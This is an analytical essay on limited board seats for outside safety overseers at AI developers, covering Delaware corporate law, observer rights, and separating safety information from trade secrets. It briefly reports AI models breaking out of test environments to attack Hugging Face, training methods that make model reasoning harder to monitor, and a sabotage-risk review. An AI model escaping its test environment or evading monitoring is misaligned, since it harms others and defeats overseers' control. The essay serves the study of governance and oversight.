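# Limited board seats for outside safety overseers at AI developers

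## What a board sees and why a safety overseer would want a seat

A limited board seat lets an outside safety overseer see how a developer of advanced AI handles the risks of its systems. The overseer attends board meetings and reads board papers but has fewer rights than ordinary members. For instance, the overseer may have no vote or may have to leave the room when certain items come up. The seat is meant to give somebody independent of management a view of decisions that affect public safety, while the company keeps control of its business and its technical secrets.

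Few people have written in detail about how such a seat should work. Two law professors, McDonnell and Rozenshtein, come fairly close in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (2024). They suggested that regulators could insist on government-appointed directors or observers at AI companies, and raised directors chosen by AI safety organisations as an alternative. They wanted one seat or a few, never a majority, so that regulators would gain information and some voice without control. They left open which meetings such a person would attend and which papers they would read, details that would largely determine what the person could learn.

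### What a company board does

Shareholders own a company, executives run it, and a board of directors stands between the two. A director is a full member of the board, with a vote and a broad right to the company's information. Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, they also owe this duty to the stockholders, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do.

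In a large company, executives nearly always do the everyday work, and the board handles a short list of major matters. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose standards many countries use as a reference, contain a typical list. The board reviews strategy, budgets and business plans, oversees big investments and acquisitions, decides how much risk the company will accept, and can choose or replace the chief executive.

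A board can dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal can be reversed within a week. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was on his way back while most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to worries about AI safety.

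Much of a board's work happens in committees, small groups of directors that each handle one subject, such as audit, pay, nominations or risk. Under the Delaware Code, a committee can exercise almost all of the board's powers, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. The detailed argument may therefore take place without the rest of the board present. The OECD recommends mechanisms to get relevant information from committees to the whole board, which suggests that the board does not always receive it otherwise. A board can also act without meeting if every member consents in writing. OpenAI's nonprofit board did this on 15 September 2024, when it set out the authority of its safety committee. A person whose only right is to attend meetings could miss such a decision.

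Directors who do not work at the company learn about it largely from documents and presentations that management prepares, such as forecasts, risk reports and incident summaries. The OECD acknowledges that these directors usually lack the access that key managers have, and suggests letting them talk directly to people like the internal auditor and the head of risk, and take outside advice at the company's expense. Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. This is sensible for ordinary business, since no part-time director could re-derive every number in a budget, but it is more of a problem for a director whose whole job is to ask whether management has the risks right.

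### Overseers, seats and three kinds of outsider

An external safety overseer here means a person from outside management chosen to judge whether a developer adequately handles the risks of its AI systems. A limited seat is a place at board meetings with fewer rights to vote, attend or read board papers than an ordinary director has. The holder might be a director with a narrowed vote, or a board observer, who attends meetings and reads papers under an agreement but has no vote and is not legally a director.

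A safety overseer with a limited board seat differs from an independent director, who has a full seat and the full set of duties. Independence mostly means not working for the company or having close financial or family ties to it or its managers. It doesn't require any knowledge of AI, so a retired banker can qualify without being able to tell a good safety test from a bad one.

Other outsiders join a board to represent somebody else, such as a government, a workforce or an investor. The OECD holds that a board should not act as an assembly of representatives from different constituencies, and that employee representatives should have the same duties as every other member and act in the company's best interest. They may report back to employees, but only within the limits of board confidentiality. On this view, a director nominated by a safety organisation would owe loyalty to the developer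 once seated, which is in tension with the reason for nominating them.

The remaining group, evaluators, has no board seat. Evaluators test a model or inspect its safeguards under a contract, and some now work inside developers with access to internal systems. They can learn a great deal about what a model does, but they need different information to understand what executives decide to do about the findings and what other considerations they weigh against them. Board meetings are one place where that information comes out.

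### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI has two boards. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC's equity when the restructuring closed, but its control comes from special shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, those shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. The *November update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain points out that the removal power is not exclusive. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose appointments the Foundation announced in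 July 2026. The PBC has its own committees for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees safety and security across OpenAI and can halt model releases, belongs to the Foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and observes the PBC's board without a vote. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose appointment the Foundation announced in September 2026, has the same two board roles and is a member of the SSC.

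### What the overseer wants

The overseer wants early notice of the start of a large training run, the release of a model, and any incident in which a system or its safeguards failed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes the general case for bringing such matters to a board. It argues that the board is the only body that oversees senior management's decisions, and that without it executives can chase short-term performance and ignore risks.

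Recent history gives the argument some support but also complicates it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, also a former director, gave evidence in the same suit and spoke of the board's "extreme concern" at a release without board communication, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Neither witness is neutral, since Toner had sat on the board that fell out with Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him, but their accounts are consistent. However, both women had full board seats. If voting directors can find out about a launch after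 the public does, attendance rights alone will not ensure that a safety overseer hears about it in time.

Part of the explanation may be that the board often doesn't decide whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage of OpenAI's safety framework in which an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's process is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen nothing in the company's share prospectus that explicitly requires such decisions to go to the board. An overseer who wants notice of releases would need a right to be told about decisions that executives make below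 board level, as well as a board seat.

A safety warning can also stop before it reaches the board, because the executives who receive it are usually the people who decide what goes into the board papers. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next, describes a possible example. Two OpenAI employees reportedly emailed top executives to warn that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during testing, months before the company's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI firm Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company takes all such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

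### What the developer fears

The developer's first worry is leaks. Board papers may set out a company's product plans, finances and negotiations, and at an AI developer they may touch on how its next models work. This information is competitively sensitive, meaning it is non-public and would help a rival, or weaken competition, if a rival had it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. The Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company had suspected them of passing information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. The three dispute OpenAI's account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI said in a statement, carried by the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*,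 that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors. Whoever is right, the dispute shows that a developer can regard a safety contact as a leak risk.

Safety contacts are not the only such risk. Prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of planting a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, which relays a Reuters investigation. The investigation also describes insiders' complaints that too many staff could read internal technical documents, though OpenAI replies that it keeps its most sensitive projects on separate, restricted systems. A company with real enemies has good reason to limit who sees its information. But if hundreds of engineers can already read a document, one more reader under a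 strict confidentiality agreement adds little risk.

Antitrust exposure is a narrower worry and depends on who the overseer is. Few people have the expertise to judge frontier AI safety, and some of them advise several developers or work for organisations that inspect several. If such a person hears one company's launch dates and then meets with its competitor, competition lawyers will be concerned even if nobody meant any harm.

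The last fear is that the board will stop speaking freely. Directors and executives need somewhere to discuss half-formed plans, admit mistakes and hear blunt legal advice. With a known critic in the room, they may have their frank discussions by phone beforehand and hold back in the meeting. This is a plausible prediction rather than a finding, and it should worry the overseer as much as the company. The OECD similarly says that employee directors' contribution depends on acceptance by the rest of the board and by management.

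### When information is meaningful

The value of a limited board seat depends on what information the overseer receives. In this section, information is meaningful if it is complete enough to show the main risks, arrives before the decision, can be checked against something other than management's word, and can be acted on. This test is a working standard with no legal force. It partly overlaps with the OECD's request that directors have "accurate, relevant and timely information", but the last two requirements come from the overseer's particular job.

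What an overseer receives is complete enough when it covers the safety-relevant information, meaning information that would change a competent overseer's judgement of the risk or of the safeguards. An overseer has little use for a price list or a copy of the model itself. A release paper that reported excellent test results, all of them true, would not be complete enough if it left out that the staff who ran the tests thought the monitoring too weak. The hard cases are facts that are both safety-relevant and commercially valuable, such as model design. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control, and Anthropic withholds model design from METR, a nonprofit evaluator to which it otherwise gives wide access, as the Hindustan Times reports.

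When an overseer needs notice depends on the decision it is trying to inform. For a long time, release was probably the right decision to watch. But OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so notice just before release would have come too late to prevent that harm. If a system can do damage during testing, the overseer needs to hear before the developer starts training or runs a risky test. Notice that early will be less complete, since there may be no finished results yet.

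There are several ways to check what management tells the board. One is internal audit, a team within the company that reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues that such a team could give directors a more accurate picture of current risk and offer whistleblowers a contact point, but concedes that senior management can capture it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* warns that auditors may also lack the technical expertise to judge an AI system. Internal auditors face the same conflict between information security and independence as the overseer, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats balancing the two as one of the main choices in setting up the function. Direct conversations with safety staff or an evaluator's unedited report would also provide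 a check. A limited seat that comes with only board papers provides no such check, so it fails this part of the test however full the papers are.

The limits on the seat matter most when an observer wants to act on what they have learned. Suppose an observer learns on Monday that a model has failed an important safety test and that executives plan to release it on Thursday. The observer can argue against the release, and a good argument from a respected expert may well persuade the board. If it doesn't, the observer has no vote and, because they owe the company confidentiality, nowhere else to take the concern. OpenAI's two observers can report what they hear to the SSC. An overseer at a developer without such a committee would need some other route in the terms of the seat, such as a right to force a delay or to take the matter to a regulator.

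## Directors, restricted votes and observers

A developer that doesn't want a safety overseer to vote has two options under Delaware law. It can make the overseer a director and restrict the vote in its charter, the founding document Delaware calls a certificate of incorporation. Or it can sign an agreement that lets the overseer attend as an observer. The two roles are very different in law, mostly with regard to information, though they would look much the same in a board meeting.

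### Cutting down a director's vote

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code, a company's charter can give some of the board's powers to someone else, who then takes on the matching duties.

Section 141(d) allows a charter to give one or more directors "voting powers greater than or less than those of other directors", and refers to directors having more or less than one vote "on any matter". An overseer could thus have a normal vote on releasing models and a small fraction of a vote on everything else. It is unclear whether "less than" includes zero, so a cautious drafter might give the overseer a hundredth of a vote on those other matters. The restriction also applies in committees unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise.

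The same section lets a company create a class of shares whose holders elect their own director. A safety organisation could hold such a class and choose the overseer, but it could not take the seat itself because every director must be a natural person. The overseer would also be harder to dismiss. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director with or without cause, but when a separate class has elected the director, only that class votes on removal without cause.

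Nothing in section 141(d) removes a director's other rights or duties when their vote is limited. Because written consents must be unanimous, on the plain wording even a director with a hundredth of a vote could force the board to meet by refusing to sign.

### A director's right to information

Under section 220(d) of the Delaware Code, "any director" may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. The subsection doesn't mention votes, so a director with a narrowed vote should have the right in full. If the company refuses, the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company disputes, can order it to open its records and can attach conditions to the inspection. The company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. Stockholders, by contrast, must make a written demand under oath, describe the records they want and show a proper purpose,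 and they mostly get only items from a fixed list.

A dispute at Morgans Hotel Group tested how far a director's right to information extends. Jason Kalisman was a director and a founding member of the company's largest stockholder. In March 2013 the other directors were preparing a financial restructuring that would transfer a Miami hotel to investors controlled by one of them. Kalisman asked what was happening and was told that nothing was planned. He learned of the restructuring on a Friday, from an email with eleven attachments totaling more than 380 pages. The board approved the deal the next day over his objection. When he sued, the company tried to withhold the legal advice it had received.

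In *Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al*, the judge, Laster (2013), largely sided with Kalisman. He described a director's right to information as "essentially unfettered" and held that a company cannot choose which directors to inform. The right covers privileged material, meaning confidential legal advice that a company can normally keep from outsiders, because all the directors are joint clients of the board's lawyers. The company also argued that Kalisman would misuse what he learned. Laster replied that fear of misuse did not justify withholding information, since the company could sue a director who broke his duties. He added that concrete evidence of a plan to misuse the information might have changed the result.

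Laster listed three situations in which a board may keep privileged material from a director:

- The director agreed in advance to have less access. Laster noted that courts had not settled how far such an agreement can go.
- The board openly set up a committee without the director, and the committee took its own legal advice.
- The director and the company had become so opposed on a matter that the director could no longer reasonably expect the board's lawyers to be acting for them.

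At Morgans the opposition counted only from the day of the vote, because the other directors had hidden their plans until then.

An advance agreement is the most likely of these for a safety overseer, since a developer could demand one as a condition of the seat. Its enforceability is uncertain. Test results and incident logs are not normally legal advice, so a developer would have even less ground for withholding them from a director. It could try to strengthen its grounds by having lawyers run its incident investigations.

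Courts sometimes limit directors' access to company records. In August 2016, a court did so because the director wanted the records in order to compete with the company or harm it, a ruling the law firm Morris James called "almost unprecedented". National Law Review's *Delaware Chancery Reiterates Directors' Right to Access Corporation Information* summarises another dispute, in which a director with ties to a controlling stockholder got most of what he asked for, but not the communications between a special committee and its own lawyers.

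### Losing the seat

A director's strong right to information lasts only as long as the director holds the seat. Ira Weiss was one of three directors of FairXchange, which ran a futures exchange, and a partner in a venture capital firm whose funds owned about 15% of it. In late 2021 the crypto company Coinbase offered to buy FairXchange. Weiss wanted to hire an investment banker and consider alternatives, but the other two directors wanted to go ahead with the sale. On 7 December he formally demanded the deal documents. The next day the holders of most of the preferred stock removed him, and the company told him his request was "no longer relevant".

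His funds eventually won access to legal advice from his time on the board, when Laster (2023) ruled in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC* that the company could not withhold it from them. The sale had closed thirteen months earlier. A ruling that late would not help a safety overseer who wanted to stop a dangerous release.

The preferred stockholders who chose Weiss also removed him. A special class of shares therefore protects an overseer only if management can't win over its holders. A single safety organisation holding the whole class would protect the overseer better than a group of investors who stand to profit from a sale.

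### What observers get instead

Observers get their rights from a loan agreement or some other contract, as Kramer Levin's *Avoiding Board Observer Liability Under Section 11 of the Securities Act* explains. Sections 141 and 220 give them none, so the contract determines which papers they receive, when the papers arrive and what the company can leave out. If the contract promises "board papers" and management emails the directors a separate memo about a failed safety test, a director left off the email could invoke the rule of equal access, but an observer would have to argue that the memo is a board paper.

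A board has a reason to send an observer out when its lawyers speak, because the joint clients in the Delaware cases are the company and its directors. A safety organisation whose contract gives it little access to information could try buying a share and demanding board minutes as a stockholder. But its purpose would have to relate to its interest as a stockholder, and the company could redact whatever it considered unrelated.

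Observers escape some of a director's liability. Tibet Pharmaceuticals sold shares to the public without disclosing that its operating business had defaulted on a loan. The defendants in the investors' lawsuit included two board observers chosen by the bank that arranged the sale. Section 11 of the federal Securities Act makes directors liable for errors and omissions in the offering document, and investors don't have to prove intent. It also covers people whom the document names as performing "similar functions".

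In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals Inc* (2019), the Third Circuit reversed a trial judge who wanted a jury to decide whether the board observers' functions were similar to those of directors. The trial judge had relied on the offering document, which said the observers might "significantly influence" the board. The appeals court noted that the observers could not vote, were aligned with the bank rather than the company, and could not be voted out by shareholders. Their seats would also end automatically, for instance once the share price had stayed at $24 or more for 15 trading days. The majority compared them to an influential outside analyst, who may sway a board without resembling a director. One judge dissented, arguing that "similar" doesn't require such a close match.

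The holding concerns only Section 11 and rests on how the offering document described the observers. Proskauer's *Third Circuit Discusses Important Differences Between Board Observers and Directors* (2019) suggests that the analysis may apply more widely, while Kramer Levin cautions that the law on observers' liability is not well developed. The Third Circuit also warned that the title "observer" would not have protected the two men if the document had given them formal powers like a director's. A safety observer with a contractual veto over releases might therefore lose some of this protection.

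The court's point about loyalty supports observer status for a safety overseer. The observers at Tibet differed from directors partly because they answered to somebody other than the shareholders. A safety observer could likewise answer openly to a safety organisation or to the public, whereas a director has to reconcile any such commitment with loyalty to the company.

The table compares the three positions under Delaware law, except on public offerings, where federal law applies. In the table, "probably" marks a reading of the statute that no ruling described here has tested.

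| | Full director | Director with a vote limited by the charter | Board observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of rights | Statute, charter and bylaws | The same, with the limit on the vote in the charter | A contract with the company |
| Access to information | Company records, and whatever the other directors receive | Probably the same | Whatever the contract promises |
| Duties | Care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders | Probably the same | Those in the contract, typically confidentiality |
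| Liability | For breach of duty, and for errors in a public offering document | Probably the same | For breach of contract; no Section 11 liability on the facts of *Obasi*; otherwise unsettled |
| Who can remove the person | Usually a majority of the voting shares, or the class that elected the director | The same | Whoever the contract names; the seat may also end automatically |
| Passing information to the nominating body | Presumed for an investor's representative unless the parties agree otherwise; unclear for a body without shares | Probably the same | Only as the contract allows |

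A developer needs a recognised legal ground to withhold a safety report from a director, and may have to defend it in court. It can withhold the same report from an observer if the contract allows this or simply doesn't require it to share. An observer's contract could promise the same papers as the directors receive, at the same time, and add things that directors don't automatically get, such as interviews with safety staff or notice of decisions taken below board level. But the developer has to agree to these terms, and it usually has more bargaining power.

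### Reporting back to the nominating body

An overseer nominated by a safety organisation will want to discuss what they learn with colleagues there. Delaware law is permissive about this when the nominating body is an investor. In the Kalisman ruling, Laster wrote that a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director who represents it. *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013), a commentary on the case, pointed out that this appears to conflict with a 1993 ruling by another Delaware judge. Laster did not have to resolve the question because Kalisman had promised not to share privileged material.

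In the FairXchange case, Weiss both managed the funds and sat on the board. Laster observed that Weiss had "only one brain" and could not keep the company's information out of his other work. When an investor's representative joins a board, the law therefore presumes that the investor may hear what the director hears. The parties can change this by contract, and the director can be liable if anybody uses the information for an improper purpose.

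These cases concern investors, and a safety organisation with no shares could not count on the same treatment. Its nominee, whether director or observer, should have written permission to share information. The permission could name the recipients and cover only safety matters, such as a failed test or an incident. A developer would probably accept this more readily than a general right to report back, especially if the organisation also works with the developer's rivals, which might raise antitrust concerns.

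### What the vote is worth

An overseer may lose little by giving up the vote. One vote in nine rarely decides anything, and directors seldom overrule a chief executive by formal vote. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) quotes an article by Joseph L. Bower which argues that overruling the chief executive is "tantamount to firing the CEO". If so, most of a director's influence comes from argument, and an observer can argue too. Kalisman's experience also suggests that a vote adds little, since he had a full one and his colleagues misled and outvoted him anyway.

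But Weiss's vote did matter, because Coinbase wanted the FairXchange board to recommend the sale unanimously and one director could prevent that. His colleagues saw him as a problem and worked with the preferred stockholders to remove him. A single vote can matter when an outside party, such as a buyer or a regulator, wants a united board. Managers also have a reason to answer a voter's questions before the meeting, if only to avoid a public split.

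The claim is roughly right for a director whose vote the charter limits, because that director still has the right to inspect records and to receive whatever the other directors receive. It is wrong for an observer, who has neither those rights nor a vote.

### Whether a seat without a vote buys candour

Some people would argue instead that an overseer learns more without a vote, because managers have less to fear from them. The best support for this is the economic model in Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), published in the *Journal of Finance*. In the model, a board both advises the chief executive and monitors them, and monitoring means taking a decision away from them. The chief executive likes advice, which makes the company more valuable, and dislikes losing control. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it depends on the chief executive for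 much of its information.

As Adams and Ferreira set it out in the working paper, events unfold in this order:

1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. A more independent board finds it less costly to monitor.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as which new project to pursue. Sometimes only the chief executive has the relevant inside information, and they decide whether to share it with the board.
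3. The board does its own research and decides how hard to monitor.
4. With some probability the monitoring succeeds and the board picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks it, after hearing the board's advice.

When deciding whether to share information with the board, the chief executive considers how the board will use it. Sharing brings better advice, but it also helps the board see the company's options and impose the one it prefers. If the board is too independent, the chief executive withholds information. Shareholders can then do better with a friendlier board, which is told more because it intervenes less.

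A simplified formula, which is not in the paper, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose that sharing information raises the chance of the board taking control from p to q. Let A be what better advice is worth to a chief executive who keeps control, and L what they lose if the board takes over. The chief executive shares the information when

(1 − q) × A > (q − p) × L

For example, A might be 10 and L might be 50. With a friendly board, sharing might raise the chance of a takeover from 5% to 10%. The left side is then 9 and the right side is 2.5, so the chief executive shares. With a tough board, sharing might raise it from 20% to 50%. The left side is then 5 and the right side is 15, so the chief executive keeps quiet. If the listener has no power, p and q are both zero, and the chief executive shares whenever the advice is worth anything.

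That last case doesn't describe a board meeting, so it is a weak argument for denying an overseer on the board a vote. A chief executive who tells an observer in the boardroom about a failed safety test also tells every director, and the directors can still vote. The observer may even raise q by explaining to them how serious the test result is. Any gain in candour is more likely in private conversations, and only if the observer doesn't report to a body with power. OpenAI's two observers belong to a committee that can halt releases, so the company's executives have less reason to see them as harmless.

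Managers can also ignore an overseer who cannot vote. In the model, the chief executive wants the board's advice because it makes projects better. But an executive determined to launch on schedule may see little value in an expert who will probably advise waiting. A is then close to zero, and the chief executive has hardly any reason to share information, even if the overseer is weak.

Adams and Ferreira also leave out rules that would punish a chief executive for withholding information. They assume such rules are not worthwhile, partly because directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need. This reasoning fits a decision about entering a new market better than it fits safety, where a competent overseer can name much of what they need in advance, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, incident reports and any safeguard that has stopped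 working. A written duty to hand these over would probably help the overseer more than relying on a weak seat to encourage managers to share information.

Comparing companies with friendly and tough boards cannot settle the matter. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach warn that a board's make-up and its behaviour influence each other. Developers that invite safety observers may already be more open than others, so their openness would be weak evidence of the seat's effect.

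Adams and Ferreira also consider splitting the two jobs between separate boards, as some European countries do. The chief executive can then speak freely to the advisers, who have no power to intervene. A developer could copy this by giving a safety adviser no vote and leaving the power to intervene with somebody else. But if the adviser can't pass on what they hear, nobody else learns of a warning that the chief executive rejects. If they can, the chief executive again has a reason to be guarded.

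### A vote on safety alone

A developer could limit the overseer's vote to safety questions instead of removing it, and section 141(d) seems to permit this. A single ordinary vote would rarely change the outcome on those questions, so a veto would give the overseer more power.

A company could create a limited seat by giving directors unequal votes. For example, nine ordinary directors could have one vote each, and the overseer could have five on safety questions. If the charter requires ten of the fourteen votes to approve a release, approval needs the overseer and at least five of the other directors. The Delaware Code also lets a charter require more than a simple majority, so both parts of this arrangement are available, although a developer would want a lawyer's view on combining them this way.

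A veto could make managers more open about safety if the charter forbids a release until the overseer agrees, although giving the board more control over safety might otherwise be expected to make them more secretive. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who stays silent has a good chance of keeping control of the decision. Under a consent rule, management cannot get a release by staying silent and has to produce enough evidence to persuade the overseer. It might still choose that evidence selectively, so the overseer would also need a director's access to the underlying records.

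The harder problem is deciding which questions count as safety questions. Whether to release a powerful model clearly counts. But a contract that promises a customer the model by March also affects safety, because it leaves less time for testing, and so does a hiring freeze in the security team. If the board's majority decides what counts, it can call a risky release a minor update. If the overseer decides, they can extend the safety vote to budgets, hiring and strategy, which the developer wanted to keep out of the overseer's control. A court could decide, but its ruling would probably come too late.

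A fixed list of events would avoid many of these arguments. It might include training runs above a certain size, public releases, changes to the company's safety rules and system restarts after a serious incident. The charter would also have to reserve these decisions for the board, since executives otherwise take many of them without a board vote. But a developer could avoid the list by keeping a training run just under the size limit, or by using a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it. A veto over releases could also do harm if it delayed a safer replacement for a model already in use.

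A reasonable compromise would give the overseer a veto over the listed events and the power to delay any other decision for perhaps two weeks. During the delay, management would have to answer the overseer's concerns in writing, and the board could then go ahead. Capping the number of delays each year would reassure a developer that fears obstruction and push the overseer to save them for serious cases.

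## Whether safety information can be separated from competitive information

A limited seat works only if the company can withhold its secrets and still show the overseer enough to judge safety. Some information is easy to separate this way, but for some of the information that matters most, it may be impossible.

### Two definitions

Competitively sensitive information would help a rival or soften competition if it were disclosed. For softening competition, the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) gives a more exact test: information is commercially sensitive if it can reduce uncertainty about how a market will operate, especially about the timing, extent and details of what competitors will do next. Prices, costs, capacity and plans to enter or leave a market can all count. Technical issues common to a whole industry and information that a company has legitimately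 published usually don't. The European Union calls the category open-ended, so a developer cannot rely on a fixed list to decide what is sensitive.

Safety-relevant information is any information that would change a competent overseer's judgement of the risk or the safeguards. It includes good news, since a passed test can change that judgement as much as a failed one.

One definition depends on what a rival would do with the information, and the other on what an overseer would conclude from it. An item can therefore meet both definitions, one of them or neither:

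| | Safety-relevant | Not safety-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitively sensitive** | A new training method that makes a model harder to monitor | The discount offered to a large customer |
| **Not competitively sensitive** | The fact that nobody monitored a particular test | The name of the firm that audits the accounts |

A company that withholds its most sensitive information could also withhold some of the best safety evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts the information auditors might see into four types: structural, procedural, operational and technical. Structural information, such as internal governance documents, is not very sensitive, but an audit of governance would be superficial without it. Auditors who could not see the most sensitive information would be unable to give any assurance about the model itself.

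### Leaks and tips to rivals

"Competitive disclosure" can refer to two harms. A trade secret, such as a training method, might leak to anyone, or a rival might learn the company's plans.

The risk of a leak depends on security and confidentiality, and even an overseer with no links to the industry could lose a laptop. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside testers who can retrain a model or examine its safety filters may learn how to get around those filters, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. The paper lists some fairly ordinary protections, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, and limiting each person to the information they need for their role. Outsiders who hold such information can also become targets. The nonprofit evaluator METR reported two security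 incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The risk of a developer's plans reaching a rival depends on the overseer's ties. Encryption doesn't help, because the overseer is allowed to know the plans and will remember them when talking to a competitor. Shared information can weaken competition even without a secret agreement between firms. In Denmark, a public transparency scheme published the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions. According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), average prices for the reported grades rose by 15–20% within a year, and researchers later concluded that the scheme had probably weakened price competition. An AI developer that knew its rival would release nothing until autumn could similarly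 keep its own prices high until then.

Leaks and the passing of plans between competitors are separate harms, and a restriction that addresses one may do nothing about the other. If an overseer has no ties to any other developer, the company has little reason to hide release dates from them unless it expects a leak. A professor who consults for three developers may be discreet and still carry plans between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI companies that share auditors. *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a paper from the business lobby Business at OECD, treats the recipient as one factor in whether sharing information raises competition concerns.

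### Six hard examples

The size and date of the next training run fit the European definition almost exactly, since they are the extent and timing of a company's future conduct. They also matter for safety. Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic privately told METR how the scale and training had changed between the two. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the changes plausibly large enough that the old model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the new one. A board overseer might manage with a rough size, such as "three to five times the last run", but would need a fairly exact date to object in time. The secrecy can also be short-lived. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI itself announced that it had restarted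 its largest training run on 28 August.

Suppose a company brings a release forward by three weeks because a competitor is about to launch. It can report the lost testing time, which is safety information, without revealing the reason, which is competitive strategy. GPT-4o's launch in 2024 shows why an overseer would want at least that much. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* relays a source's claim that OpenAI planned the party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners, though a member of its preparedness team admitted that the testing schedule was tight. But without the reason, an overseer can't tell how firm a date is. If a test goes badly, executives will probably delay a launch they had scheduled for convenience, but may not delay one meant to beat a rival.

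Safety information is probably hardest to separate from competitive information when a training method raises capability but makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch bad behaviour. Not For Private Gain reports a rumour that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) accused OpenAI of putting performance and profit first with changes that would make abuse harder to detect. A developer could tell an overseer that its monitors now catch, say, 60% of planted misbehaviour instead of 90%, and keep the method secret. But the overseer would want to know whether the problem can be fixed and whether it will get worse in larger models, and both answers depend on how the method works. If the model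 has stopped reasoning in readable words, for instance, describing the safety problem would also reveal to a rival what kind of method succeeded.

The share of computing power that goes to safety work is easier to separate from competitive information. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the non-public information that auditors should receive. A rival learns little from a percentage without the total, which would reveal the company's capacity. But the percentage can mislead an overseer. If a company gives safety 10% of 100 units one year and 6% of 300 units the next, the share falls while the amount rises from 10 units to 18. The figure also depends on what counts as safety work, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. An overseer would need to know how the company defines safety work and whether the absolute amount is rising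 or falling. Checking the figure is harder still, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will have to take such claims on trust in less intensive audits.

An incident log can reveal that an unreleased model exists and roughly what it can do. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face involved such a model. A company can protect most of the secret by giving the model a code name, but it should use the same name everywhere. Otherwise an overseer who reads about a serious incident in July may not realise that the model up for release in October is the one that caused it.

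When a customer contract loosens safeguards, an overseer needs to know which safeguards are off and for whom, but not the price. The customer's name is harder to withhold, because turning off a filter against hacking advice is reasonable for a bank's security team but alarming for an unknown company. A description such as "large regulated bank" might replace the name. It is unclear how much of such contracts OpenAI's existing overseers see. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose whether the SSC reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

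### The argument for separating them

The case for keeping competitive information from an overseer runs roughly as follows:

1. Overseers need results, such as test scores and incident reports, rather than recipes, meaning the details of how the company built the model.
2. The company can summarise the results without giving away the recipes.
3. The overseer can trust the summary.
4. Therefore, the overseer can judge safety without seeing competitive secrets.

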